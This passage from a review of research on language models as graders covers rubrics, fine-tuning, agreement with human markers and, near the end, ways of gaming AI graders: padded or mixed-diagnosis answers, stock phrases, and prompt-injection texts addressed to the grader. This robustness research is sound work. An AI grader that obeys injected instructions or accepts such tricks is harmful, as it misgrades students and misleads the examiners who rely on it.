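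Qwen3.5 9B beat OpenChat overall, but OpenChat got nearly four times as many of the hardest answers right. Cong and colleagues interpret this as a difference in robustness, and suggest that a grader whose accuracy declines gradually as answers get harder may be the better choice in practice. The mix of models could also explain the result. The set has four Qwen models and only one OpenChat model, and models from one family may well make the same mistakes. Answers that the Qwen models get wrong would then count as hard, and a model that makes different mistakes would look robust on them.

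Difficulty seems to depend partly on the answers themselves. When the team split the models into two random halves and estimated each answer's difficulty from each half, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.79. Answers tended to be harder to grade if they were further in meaning from the reference answer (a correlation of −0.30 between similarity and difficulty on one measure) or unlike other students' answers (0.21). Length made almost no difference. These relationships are weak, since a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation, but they suggest that a student who makes the right point in an unusual way is somewhat more likely to be misgraded.

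The harder the answer, the more often the models labelled it "partially correct", even when it was correct, contradictory or irrelevant. They often labelled partially correct hard answers as correct. Even a model as large as Qwen 2.5-72B gave partial credit to irrelevant answers. Cong and colleagues propose, but did not test, splitting the decision into steps. The grader would first check whether the answer is relevant, then whether it contains correct statements, contradicts the reference or leaves something out.

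### Rubric detail

A more explicit rubric might also help with borderline answers. In *Automated Scoring of Short Answer Questions with Large Language Models*, Frohn, Burleigh and Chen (2025) had several off-the-shelf models score high-school mathematics and English answers with three different rubrics, and compared the results with human scores. The models did better with more detailed rubrics, but their performance also varied by question. Several models predicted the human scores almost perfectly on many questions in both subjects, and less well on others.

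A question in the German benchmark *Alice* shows what a rubric adds. Students had measured the output of a solar cell and had to write two "the more..., the more..." statements about how to position it. Under the rubric, an answer is partially correct, the middle level, if it has one such statement about either the angle of the light or the illuminated area. It reaches the top level if it has two statements that cover both. One student wrote, in translation, "The more different the angle is, the more different the readings are too." The student doesn't say which angle is better, and a strict marker without the rubric could easily give the answer no credit. The rubric makes it partially correct because it is one statement about the angle.

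*Alice* also tests models without a rubric. The prompt contained the rubric's description of each level in one condition and only the names of the levels (incorrect, partially correct, correct) in the other. The table gives QWK for the overall score.

| Model | Names of levels only | Rubric text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.55 |
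| Mistral 7B | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.36 |

The gains are striking, but they overstate the value of a good rubric because neither prompt included the question or a sample answer. Without the rubric, the model had only a student's sentence and three labels, and had to infer what the student was responding to. The rubric supplied that context as well as the marking criteria. The experiment therefore compares a rubric with almost no information, whereas Frohn and colleagues compared rubrics with one another, which is closer to the choice an examiner faces.

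Adding text to the rubric does not always help, either. Besides an overall score, the German answers have separate scores for the scientific concepts a student uses and for skills such as reasoning from evidence. When the researchers added the question and a sample solution to the rubric, GPT-5 mini's QWK on the skills scores rose from 0.24 to 0.33, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.17 to 0.03. Smaller models may be less able to find the relevant parts of a longer prompt.

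### Encoders and decoders with the same training

*Alice* compares encoders and decoders more fairly than Hardy's data allowed. The researchers fine-tuned both kinds of model on ASAP-SAS, with one model for all ten questions. Each model, including the decoders, produced a number for how well an answer fitted each rubric level, so none had to write out a score.

| Model | Kind | Mean QWK | Mean QWK with the question added |
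|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | Encoder | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| RoBERTa base | Encoder | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| ModernBERT base | Encoder | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Decoder | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Decoder | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The decoders did better, but they are also much larger, with 1 and 3 billion parameters against roughly 0.1 billion for BERT base, and size may explain some or all of their lead. Even so, the results suggest that a decoder's architecture is not itself a serious handicap in grading. It seems more likely that decoders lose accuracy when they have to write a score without having been trained on marked answers.

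A 2019 system with hand-designed features and a separate model for each question had already reached a mean of 0.79. On the question about Rose's character, the best of the new models reached 0.75, still far below human agreement.

### Changing the dataset

Seuti and Ray Choudhury built S-GRADES, the most extensive test across datasets, from six essay datasets and eight short-answer datasets. They ran GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on all fourteen, with six kinds of prompt. One gave the model five marked examples, another gave it general principles of scoring, and a third asked it to work out what best explained the student's answer. The other three each combined two of these.

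Average QWK on the short answers was between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on the model, which is far below most of the figures for graders that had a rubric. The prompt templates that Seuti and Ray Choudhury print contain the question, the range of scores and in some cases general principles (for example, that an answer must explain its reasoning), but not the question's own rubric. The low averages may be due more to the missing rubric than to the models.

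Seuti and Ray Choudhury conclude that short answers are harder to grade than essays, on which the average QWK was 0.42 to 0.43. This conclusion depends heavily on one dataset. On the essays from the 2012 competition, GPT-4o mini scored between 0.92 and 0.95 with every kind of prompt. If the six essay datasets count equally, its average on the other five is about 0.32, which is no better than the short-answer results. The high score may also be misleading. The competition had eight sets of essays, with scales from 0–3 to 0–60. If the QWK was calculated over all eight sets together, a grader could get much of the way to a high score just by using the right scale for each set.

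The best prompt also changed from one dataset to another. On engineering answers, Gemini had a QWK of −0.20 when prompted with examples, which is worse than chance, and 0.26 when prompted with principles. On chemistry answers, examples did better than principles, with a QWK of 0.70 compared to 0.51. The engineering test had only 198 answers, so its figures are rather noisy, but a difference of 0.46 from changing the prompt is larger than most differences between models.

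Examples from the wrong dataset also reduce agreement with human graders. Seuti and Ray Choudhury used marked examples from ASAP-SAS to grade short English writing tasks by Chinese students. QWK fell by 9% for Gemini, 13% for GPT-4o mini and 17% for Llama. When the examples were essays and the answers to grade were short, it fell by 13% to 76%. Seuti and Ray Choudhury made only one random selection of examples, and the scales differ (0–3 for ASAP-SAS, 0–16 for the writing tasks), which might have misled the models about what counts as a high mark. Whatever the cause, a teacher can't safely reuse examples from another course.

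Model rankings are no more stable than prompt rankings. In the test by Cong and colleagues, OpenChat came eighth of seventeen models on SciEntsBank but first on Beetle, with 57.7%. The smallest Qwen model rose from 19.7% on SciEntsBank to 41.2% on Beetle, while the next size up fell from 45.5% to 32.2%. Both datasets are about science, use the same five labels and come from the same research competition. If rankings change this much between such similar datasets, a leaderboard based on one dataset is a poor guide to which model will do best on another.

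### New questions

A fine-tuned model has an advantage on questions for which it has already seen marked answers. *Report on the BEA 2026 Shared Task on Rubric-based Short Answer Scoring* (Gombert, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for German short answers that measured how much of that advantage remains on new questions. Teams received marked answers to science and mathematics questions, each with a rubric. They then graded new answers to those questions and, separately, answers to questions that were not in the training data. Each test had a two-label version and a three-label version.

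*RETUYT-INCO at BEA 2026 Shared Task 2* (Sastre, Remersaro and colleagues, 2026) reports official two-label results of 0.674 QWK on new answers and 0.49 on new questions. The team's main method has a language model write a grading prompt from marked examples, which is hard to do well for a new question that has none. The team ranked fourth on both tests, so the other teams' scores probably fell on new questions too. Gombert and colleagues conclude that new questions remain "a central challenge".

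The same team scored 0.729 on new answers with three labels, higher than its result with two. This seems to contradict what Deng and colleagues found, but the measures differ. With two labels, QWK is identical to Cohen's kappa, while with three it penalises confusion between neighbouring labels only lightly. Whether agreement falls as categories are added therefore depends partly on how the measure treats near misses. The team also tried several methods and may have entered different systems in the two tests.

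The winning team fine-tuned Qwen models, turned the rubrics into checklists and decision trees, supplied background knowledge and let several models vote. It came first on both new answers and new questions. In IWM's *AI grades student answers* (2026), an announcement from the team's institute, lab head Detmar Meurers argues that reliable grading requires specially designed methods and that general AI applications are not enough. The runner-up's experience partly supports this. Netresearch's *When AI Grading Should Hold Back* reports that, in the runner-up's trials, the best open model it had fine-tuned did better than the best commercial model it had only prompted. It also reports that the team finished second in three of the four tests and was between 0.006 and 0.017 behind the winner across all four.

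*Alice* extends the competition's dataset and divides the questions differently between training and testing, so its figures are not comparable with the competition's. The fine-tuned model in the next table is the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B, which was given the question, the sample solution and the rubric. GPT-5 mini was given the same information for concepts and skills, but for the overall score it was given only the rubric. All figures are QWK.

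| Score | Fine-tuned Llama, new answers | Fine-tuned Llama, new questions | Prompted GPT-5 mini, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Concepts | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Skills | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Every question is new to a model prompted without examples, so it loses no advantage when the questions change. GPT-5 mini, a small, cheap model at the time of testing, came close to the fine-tuned model on the overall score and beat every fine-tuned model in the study on concepts. It was far behind on skills, although the gap is much smaller on F1, at 0.60 against 0.65. The case for fine-tuning is therefore strong for an examination board that reuses its questions, but considerably weaker for a teacher who writes new ones every term.

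On the new questions, Llama's QWK on concepts fell by 0.19, while that of XLM-RoBERTa, an older encoder, fell by 0.40, from 0.66 to 0.26. If the new questions were just harder, all the fine-tuned models should have lost about the same amount. Some models evidently learn more about particular questions, and less about how to apply a rubric, than others do. Difficulty may still explain part of the drop. The researchers held out 22 of the 112 questions at random, and only 17 of those have scores for concepts and skills, so it is quite possible that they drew harder ones by chance.

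Human markers agreed with each other on the concept scores at a QWK of 0.72 in physics, 0.84 in biology and 0.86 in chemistry. The fine-tuned model's 0.83 on familiar questions is within that range, but its 0.65 on new questions is below all three.

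## Comparisons with human markers in real courses and examinations

Most of the agreement figures so far come from curated public datasets. A lecturer needs to know how well a model will grade answers to their own questions, given their own marking habits. Several teams have run models on coursework and exam answers that people had also marked. Two of these studies reached nearly opposite results, although both report using GPT-4o.

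Jade and Yartsev (2025), in *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation*, used ChatGPT to regrade answers from a University of Sydney postgraduate course on managing patients on ventilators. They caution against using language models to grade postgraduate coursework. Byun, Rajwal and Choi (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Grader*, tested GPT-4o on quizzes from an undergraduate computational linguistics course and call it "a dependable grading assistant".

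| | Mechanical ventilation | Computational linguistics |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 215 | About 50 |
| What each score covers | One clinical case | One quiz of 10–16 questions |
| Scores compared | 557 | 258 |
| Possible marks | 10 | 2.0–3.2, depending on the quiz |
| Human markers per answer | One | One |
| Average gap, model minus human | −1.34 | −0.055 |
| Main measure of agreement | Intraclass correlation, 0.086 | Pearson correlation, 0.98 |

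The model was harsher than the human marker in both courses. On a ten-point scale, the gap in the linguistics course would be only about 0.2 points. The two teams may have used different models, because Jade and Yartsev refer to ChatGPT 4o but give its technical name as "gpt-4-turbo", an older model's name. The marks also differed in ways that push the two headline figures further apart.

### Pooled quizzes and narrow ranges

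The correlation of 0.98 pools all five linguistics quizzes. The quizzes had different numbers of questions, and their average human marks ranged from 1.74 to 3.00. Matching those differences raises the correlation even if the grader can't tell a good student from a weak one. Within single quizzes, the correlation ranged from 0.62 to 0.97.

The averages and test statistics that Byun and colleagues report imply that roughly 85% of the variation in the human marks was between quizzes and 15% was between students taking the same quiz. A program that gave every student the average mark for the quiz, without reading any answers, would therefore reach a correlation of about 0.92 with the human marks.

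The exact agreement of 55%, on the other hand, makes the model look worse than it was. It is based on total scores for quizzes of 10 to 16 questions, so one disagreement is enough to prevent a match. GPT-4o's total was lower than the teaching assistant's in 38.8% of cases and higher in 6.2%. The average difference was 0.069 points and the smallest step on any question is 0.1, so the two probably disagreed on about one answer in twenty, or more if some errors cancelled out. The journal version, *LLM-as-a-Grader* (2026), adds a Cohen's kappa of 0.515 for the same totals.

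The correlations do not reflect the model's harshness. On the quiz about language models, GPT-4o's marks had a correlation of 0.94 with the teaching assistant's, but they were lower by an average of 0.104 points. The average absolute gap was also 0.104 points, which means that GPT-4o gave practically no student a higher mark than the teaching assistant did.

In the ventilation course, the spread of marks probably worked against the model. Suppose a grader's errors have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 mark and are unrelated to the human mark. If the human marks have a standard deviation of $s$, the correlation between the two is

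$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 1}}$$

The next table shows how the results for this grader change as the human marks get closer together. The last column is for a grader that also gives every answer 1.34 marks too few.

| Standard deviation of human marks | Correlation | Intraclass correlation | Intraclass correlation, 1.34 marks too harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
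| 1 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

Within each column, the grader makes the same errors in every row, and only the students differ. When nearly all the students deserve similar marks, the grader's errors make up more of the variation in its marks.

Jade and Yartsev do not report the spread of the expert's marks, but it can be estimated from their other figures. The average gap, the spread of the differences and the intraclass correlations together imply that the variances of the expert's and the model's marks add up to about 5.3. A separate analysis of repeated runs puts the model's variance at about 4.1. If both figures refer to the ten-point scale, the expert's marks had a standard deviation of only about 1, compared with 2 for the model's. This fits Jade and Yartsev's observation that the model was less likely to give full marks.

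The measured agreement also depends on the choice of statistic. The study gives three versions of the intraclass correlation for single raters, of which 0.086 is the lowest and the others are 0.201 and 0.269. The 0.269 version ignores any constant gap between the raters, so adding 1.34 marks to every answer would have removed the harshness but still left poor agreement.

A narrow range can't excuse the result completely. More than 60% of the model's marks differed from the expert's by more than one mark, the most that Jade and Yartsev consider acceptable in a high-stakes examination, and that count does not depend on a correlation. The differences had a standard deviation of 1.97 marks, nearly twice the error assumed in the table above. (The text of the study gives 1.55, but only 1.97 is consistent with its intraclass correlations.)

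### What the graders had to judge

The rubrics probably explain much of the remaining difference. In the linguistics course, an answer earned full marks if it was relevant and contained one or two key ideas from the reference answer, even if details were missing. The teaching assistants followed this policy, and the model's prompt explained it with an example. On the last quiz, which had 14 questions, the average human mark was 2.70 out of 2.8 points, so the model mostly had to recognise answers that were good enough.

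Jade and Yartsev used rubrics written for human experts without adapting them. Some items were checklists, such as one mark for each of four ways to give a patient oxygen. Others required much more judgement. One was worth up to four marks for explaining how the evidence supports a choice of rescue treatment, with levels described as "excellent", "strong", "satisfactory" and "minimal". To apply that scale, a marker has to know the medical evidence and probably also the standard expected of students on this course.

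Agreement was highest on the checklists, but their average intraclass correlation was only 0.21, even on the version that ignores constant differences between markers. For the other three types of item, it was 0.09 or lower. The checklist figure is surprisingly low for a task that only requires finding four treatments in a text. It may be low because almost every student named all four, which would leave little variation in the marks, but the study does not report the spread of marks for each item.

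Neither study can show how much of the disagreement came from errors by the model. In the ventilation course, the model was compared only with one expert's recorded marks, and that expert may have been unusually generous. In the linguistics course, two doctoral students divided the answers between them, so no answer has two human marks. The courses also differ in subject, level, prompt and possibly model. Only an experiment that changed these one at a time could show how much each affected the results.

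### Strict and lenient graders

GPT models graded too harshly in both courses. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) also found harsh grading in a bioinformatics course, where some models lowered students' grades by missing many criteria that teaching assistants had marked as satisfied. Other models have been too lenient.

Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, compared three inexpensive models on the same 3,041 answers. The answers came from computer science assessments at a Spanish university in 2025–26 and averaged 542 characters (about 90 words). An instructor marked each from 0 to 10. All three models received the same instructions, along with the question, the answer and the instructor's ideal answer.

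| Model | Correlation with instructor | Average absolute error | Mean bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.81 | 1.39 | −0.55 |
| Qwen Flash | 0.79 | 1.61 | +1.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.82 | 1.22 | +0.06 |

The correlations are almost the same, yet a student would get 1.83 marks more on average from Qwen than from DeepSeek.

Adding or subtracting a constant does not correct a model's marks well if its bias depends on the topic, as it did here. DeepSeek was 1.16 marks too harsh on questions about software architecture but 0.32 too lenient on questions about Spring Boot, a tool for building web applications. Adding 0.55 to all its marks would reduce the error on software architecture to 0.61 but increase the error on Spring Boot to 0.87. Qwen was 2.27 marks too lenient on the Spring Boot questions. All three models were most accurate on software testing, which Zhao and colleagues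 attribute to its well-defined procedures.

The written comments suggest one reason the models were lenient. On answers that the instructor gave 0 to 2 marks, 31.5% of the instructor's comments pointed out a misunderstanding, but only 5% to 7% of the models' comments did. The models mostly listed what was missing. Zhao and colleagues counted misunderstandings by searching for words such as "incorrect", so they may have missed comments that corrected an error without using them. Still, a grader that checks only whether an answer mentions the expected points could give credit for points that are wrong.

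An instructor who only means to make a model stricter can also make its marks less accurate. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, using two university exams in which students wrote computer code rather than short answers. They added a few sentences telling the model to be harsh, award the lowest defensible score and never give partial credit for code that doesn't run. On a computer vision exam with 570 students, this raised the average error of 14 out of 17 open models to at least 8 marks out of 35. Three of them gave almost everyone zero.

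The leading commercial models did better but also became less accurate. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 marks, and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17. An instruction that worsens grading on one exam can improve it on another. On the machine learning exam, the same sentences made seven of the 17 open models more accurate, because those models had been marking too generously.

Two people marked every script in these exams, so the model's error can be compared with the disagreement between human markers. On the computer vision exam, the two human totals differed by 2.61 marks on average, and by 0.85 to 3.55 depending on the pair of markers. Gemini 3 Flash differed from the average of the two by 1.64 marks. Comparing with an average favours the model, but Gemini also did better when Habibullah and colleagues used a fairer test that treated it as a third marker.

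### Questions that ask for more than recall

Jade and Yartsev's results by type of rubric suggest that agreement falls as a question demands more judgement. *Automatic Short-Answer Grading in Sustainability Education* (2026) examined this more directly, using 232 answers from a university course. The rubric followed Bloom's revised taxonomy, which ranks mental tasks from remembering facts up to evaluating and creating. The study compared scores from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 with the human markers' consensus scores.

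The four models agreed moderately with human markers on total scores, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between 0.585 and 0.640. Agreement on the separate criteria fell as the cognitive level rose and was notably low for the higher skills. The study concludes that the models are suitable for checking basic comprehension, but that assessing complex reasoning still needs human oversight.

That seems reasonable, although human markers may well agree less with each other at the higher levels too. Their intraclass correlations in this course ranged from 0.667 to 0.800, so they were far from unanimous. To show that evaluation questions are especially hard for models, a study would have to compare the model's decline with the decline among human markers at each level.

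The models' correlations with the human scores were almost identical, from 0.660 to 0.668. The overlap between each model's score distribution and the human one varied much more, from 0.68 to 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match). As in the Spanish course, the models ranked students about equally well but used the scale differently.

### Longer assignments at three universities

*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of whether a result from one institution applies at another. It covers 761 psychology assignments, including exam essays, coursework essays and research reports. These are much longer than short answers, averaging between 1,325 and 1,730 words depending on the university. Staff had marked them on the usual British percentage scale, where 70 or more is a First, the highest class of degree.

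The researchers compared 27 prompts for each model on a fifth of the assignments, then tested the prompt with the smallest error on the rest.

| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, QWK | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, QWK | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, QWK | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Weighted average of the three, QWK | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
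| Weighted average of the three, average error in marks | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Standard deviation of human marks | 9.0 | 7.0 | 11.2 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities. Some of the gaps between models are small enough to be due to chance, but the gaps between universities are much larger. Agreement was about twice as high at Cambridge as at Manchester Metropolitan, so one university's result would have been a poor guide to the other's.

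Cambridge and Nottingham have the same average error, but QWK is 0.61 at Cambridge and 0.42 at Nottingham, partly because Nottingham's marks are the most tightly bunched of the three universities. The models were also somewhat less accurate at Nottingham on assignments of the same degree class. Marks at Manchester Metropolitan are the most spread out, which should raise QWK, but the errors are so much larger that agreement is the lowest of the three. Only about an eighth of the difference in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge comes from the mix of grades. The rest comes from less accurate marking of work in the same grade band, for reasons the study could not identify.

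The best prompt also depended on the model and the university. Changing the prompt moved Gemini's typical error from 8.6 to 11.9 marks, but GPT's only from 8.8 to 9.5. Giving the models the university's full rubric increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks and helped neither of the others. *Alice* found the opposite for short science answers. A likely reason is that the German rubrics list the statements an answer must contain, whereas the universities' criteria concern general qualities such as critical analysis and command of sources.

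All three models gave marks too close to the middle of the scale. Where human marks for two assignments differed by ten, the models' marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3. Work that staff had marked below 50 received 11.6 marks too many on average, and work that staff had given a First received 11.9 too few. Some of this would happen even with a perfect grader, because the highest and lowest human marks are partly due to luck, and a second marker would tend to give less extreme ones. But the models' marks had as little as 46% of the spread of the human marks, which is hard to explain by luck alone.

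Corsi and colleagues tried to correct these biases after the marking. Adding 3.9 to each of Claude's marks raised its QWK from 0.39 to 0.46 and cut its average error from 7.39 to 6.71 marks. Also stretching the marks to match the spread of the human marks raised QWK to 0.49 but increased the average error to 7.58. A university could therefore improve QWK while making marks less accurate on average.

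Combining the models did not help much either, because they tended to make the same errors. All three missed the human mark in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Corsi and colleagues conclude that agreement among models is no sign that they are right. However, each assignment has only one official mark, and if that mark was wrong, three accurate models would all appear to err in the same direction. A second human mark would be needed to tell how often that happened.

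Human markers can disagree substantially in national examinations. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8.5% of the 7,672 essays in Estonia's 2024 upper-secondary exam needed a third marker because the first two were more than 30% apart. Of 96 appeals that year, 60% led to a higher score. The researchers also tested models on essays from a trial exam, with a required length of about 200 or 400 words, and the automated scores tended to fall within the range of the human ones. This is encouraging, but that range is easier to fall within when the two human markers are far apart.

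### What a local trial can establish

Corsi and colleagues argue that a university needs evidence from its own assessments, and needs to collect it again whenever the model changes. The main expense is having people mark enough answers for comparison, preferably twice. Running the model costs little. Byun and colleagues estimated that grading one quiz for 50 students, or 700 answers, would cost less than a dollar.

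A small trial can show whether a model generally marks more harshly than humans do. If the differences between model and human marks vary as much as they did in the ventilation course, 100 answers are enough to estimate the average gap to within about 0.4 of a mark on a ten-point scale, which would easily detect a gap of 1.34. Checking each topic separately or choosing between many prompts takes far more answers. Corsi and colleagues compared 27 prompts on 27 assignments from Cambridge, and found that the best prompt for a single university was too unstable to rely on.

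Such trials measure agreement on answers written for a human reader. Jade and Yartsev took their answers from the course's records for 2020 to 2024, a period that began before ChatGPT existed. Byun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's marks with those of teaching assistants, and had told students only that anonymised course data might be used for research. Students in the Spanish course gave informed consent and answered under normal assessment conditions, and an instructor marked their work. The British students volunteered assignments that staff marked as usual. They knew that the researchers would send the texts to outside companies' models, but had nothing to gain from influencing the result.

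Students had even less reason to try to fool the grader in the Estonian trial exam. Some wrote only a title, a few words or a poem, but these were hardly attempts to win marks. Karjus and colleagues tested prompt injection separately. None of these studies reports that students expected a model to decide their grade. In *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator*, Chiang, Chen and colleagues describe a course in which more than 1,000 students did have access to the GPT-4 grader that assessed them, and some gamed it.

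## Tests with answers meant to mislead the grader

Most of what researchers know about gaming comes from answers they wrote or altered themselves. Some imitate knowledge, for instance by listing several diagnoses in the hope that one is right. Others contain instructions to the grader. Deng and colleagues tested a grader that rejected more than 90% of the texts they submitted in place of answers, but the one Karjus and colleagues tested raised the score of every essay that contained an injected instruction.

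### Copied words, summaries and lists of diagnoses

The most detailed evidence on gaming without instructions comes from the US National Board of Medical Examiners. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues tested the board's matching grader on 71 questions from an end-of-semester medicine exam, using 36,735 answers from 24,235 examinees. They trained the grader on about 70% of these answers, and it reached an F1 of 0.98 on the rest. At that level, a grader wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects a total of about 3 answers for every 100 right answers it accepts.

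The team then generated three kinds of answers that an examinee unsure of the diagnosis might try. All should be marked incorrect, even those that name the right diagnosis alongside a wrong one. The table gives the false-positive rates before the team added countermeasures, along with the rates for GPT-4 on a smaller sample.

| Kind of answer | Answers given to the matching grader | Matching grader | GPT-4 (100 answers of each kind) |
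|---|---|---|---|
| Words taken from the question | 14,657 | 6.1% | 11% |
| Summary of the case | 573 | 18.9% | 3% |
| Right and wrong diagnoses together | 584 | 43.5% | 1% |

A single false-positive rate for all the generated answers would be misleading. The matching grader accepted more than two in five of the mixed answers, but its pooled rate would be only about 8% because 93% of the generated answers consist of copied words.

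The mixed answers probably do so well because a text that includes the right diagnosis usually resembles stored answers that give that diagnosis alone. Adding a wrong diagnosis weakens the match, but often not enough to change the result. An earlier study by Baldwin and colleagues, which Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues cite, found much the same. Listing several answers, only one of them correct, succeeded 57% of the time, while copied words and summaries succeeded 6% to 16% of the time.

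Some questions are also easier to game than others. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues plotted the answer embeddings for two questions, and the gamed answers overlapped heavily with the correct ones for one question but were mostly separate for the other. An exam board that looks only at the average over 71 questions could therefore miss a few that are very easy to exploit.

GPT-4 saw only the question and the examinee's answer. The team also tried two prompts with sample correct answers but reported results only for the prompt that did best overall, which slightly inflates GPT-4's measured performance. The figures are also imprecise because 100 answers is a small sample. GPT-4's true false-positive rate for copied words could be between about 6% and 19%, so it may be no worse than the matching grader on those answers. Its advantage on mixed answers is far too large to be due to chance.

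GPT-4 also accepted 6% of the real wrong answers. Based on the team's reported accuracy and precision, that was two answers out of about 33, too few to show whether copied words mislead GPT-4 more often than ordinary mistakes do.

GPT-4's explanations of its scores show that, unlike the matching grader, it could use its knowledge of the subject to fill in what an examinee left out. When an answer was a string of general words with no diagnosis, GPT-4 sometimes worked out the diagnosis from the question and gave the examinee credit for it. It also accepted some summaries that never named the disease but listed symptoms that pointed to it.

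All of these gamed answers were simulated. A program drew the copied words at random, and a real examinee would presumably choose more carefully, but that may not help much. When Baldwin and colleagues had a content expert pick keywords from each question, the success rate stayed within the same range of 6% to 16%. Listing diagnoses is the more realistic threat because it comes naturally to someone who has narrowed the possibilities to two or three.

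### Several answers at once

GPT-4's low error rate on mixed answers fits the results of *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used language models to compare answers with a reference answer, the same task as the medical board's but without stored examples. The questions came from two difficult multiple-choice tests for AI models, with the choices removed. Two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered each question normally, then wrote versions that were padded, gave several possible answers when the model was unsure, or contradicted the right answer after giving it.

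The manipulated answers mostly scored lower than the normal ones. The main exception was Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of the four graders, which gave inflated scores on some groups of questions. Khatore and colleagues conclude that this kind of grading is generally robust to low-effort manipulation.

That conclusion is reasonable for answers that contradict themselves but weaker for answers that hedge, because the models that wrote the hedged answers often made them vague as well. In one example, the normal answer says that the wavelengths of light from a lithium ion are one-ninth of those from hydrogen, while the hedged version says only that they are shorter by some factor related to the atomic number. A lower grade for the hedged version reflects the missing figure more than it shows resistance to a trick. A student who lists two precise answers is harder to grade, and the medical study tests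 that case better.

### Padding, stock phrases and answers to other questions

Older software often rewarded length. In an earlier study by Ravindran and Choi, repeating an entire essay raised the score from a transformer-based grader by an average of 0.93 on a scale of 1 to 6. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tried this and several other changes on a newer system that uses GPT-5 models to look for particular features in an answer and a regression trained on human ratings to convert these into a score from 1 to 5.

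The 545 answers come from a test of personal and professional skills. In one question, two friends leading a group project disagree about whether to impose a strict schedule, and students explain how the pair could have worked better with the group. Scores are meant to reflect signs of a skill such as collaboration, not the quality of the writing.

| Change | Average length in words | Average score |
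|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 107 | 2.82 |
| Statement of the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| Restatement of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 |
| Stock phrase added | 66 | 3.28 |
| Answer moved to another question on the same skill | 54 | 2.38 |
| Answer moved to a question on a different skill | 54 | 1.69 |

Padding had almost no effect on the average score, and repetition lowered it. The stock phrase, a general statement of good intentions, raised the average by 0.17. The gain was probably larger for weak answers, since the standard deviation of the scores also fell, from 1.17 to 1.02. Walsh and Ivan tested only one phrase and say that combinations of phrases need more study. Using the phrase may not be pure gaming, because a student who writes it has said something relevant, though not much.

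Moving answers to other questions shows what a student might gain by memorising an answer in advance. Answers moved to another question on the same skill kept about two-thirds of their marks above the minimum, and only 13% received the lowest possible score. Answers moved to a question on a different skill kept about one-third, and only 35% received the lowest score. Walsh and Ivan consider the penalties appropriate, but nobody marked the mismatched answers by hand. Some may have deserved partial credit, since advice on settling a disagreement can apply to more than one scenario.

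Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test, and they studied only one system. The system's design may also partly explain its resistance to padding, because its language models detect specified features and repeating a feature doesn't add a new one. A model that gives each answer an overall mark could behave differently.

### Changes of wording

A grader should also give the same mark to two answers that make the same point in different words. Otherwise, honest students lose marks for their phrasing, and others can gain marks by finding phrasing that scores higher.

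Deng and colleagues used a program to alter answers in SciEntsBank and had Qwen 2.5-72B grade the altered answers. Paraphrases, added hyphens and unusual characters made little difference to agreement with the human marks, or improved it slightly. Typing errors, scanning errors and irrelevant extra words reduced agreement, and replacing words with synonyms reduced it most.

The drop for synonyms is hard to interpret because the program replaced words without checking that the sentence still made sense. Deng and colleagues examined two answers counted as wrongly rejected after the change, and found that a substitution could alter the meaning or break the grammar. In such cases, the human mark was given to the original answer and may not be right for the new one. Some of the apparent errors are therefore probably correct decisions, but two examples are too few to estimate how many.

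In Walsh and Ivan's test, the average score hardly changed until the program had altered about 30% of the characters, when a person can barely read the text. This seems to conflict with the effect of typing errors on Qwen, but Deng and colleagues compared each score with a human mark, while Walsh and Ivan compared averages, which can stay the same even if many individual scores go up and others go down. The GPT-5 models may also be better than Qwen at reading damaged text.

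Answers written in more complex language scored slightly higher. Walsh and Ivan had GPT-5 mini rewrite the answers at different reading levels, from about third grade to first-year university. The average score rose from 2.89 for the simplest versions to 3.22 for the most complex. The test is not supposed to measure vocabulary or sentence length, but the simplest versions were also about a fifth shorter than the originals and may have lost some content.

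### Prompt injection

Deng and colleagues tested prompt injection by replacing students' answers with fixed texts, some nearly empty and others addressed to the grader. Qwen 2.5-72B rejected more than 90% of them, labelling them irrelevant, contradictory or outside the subject. The study gives the number of examples per group as 1,000 in one place and 500 in another. It reused each text across many questions, so there were fewer distinct texts than examples.

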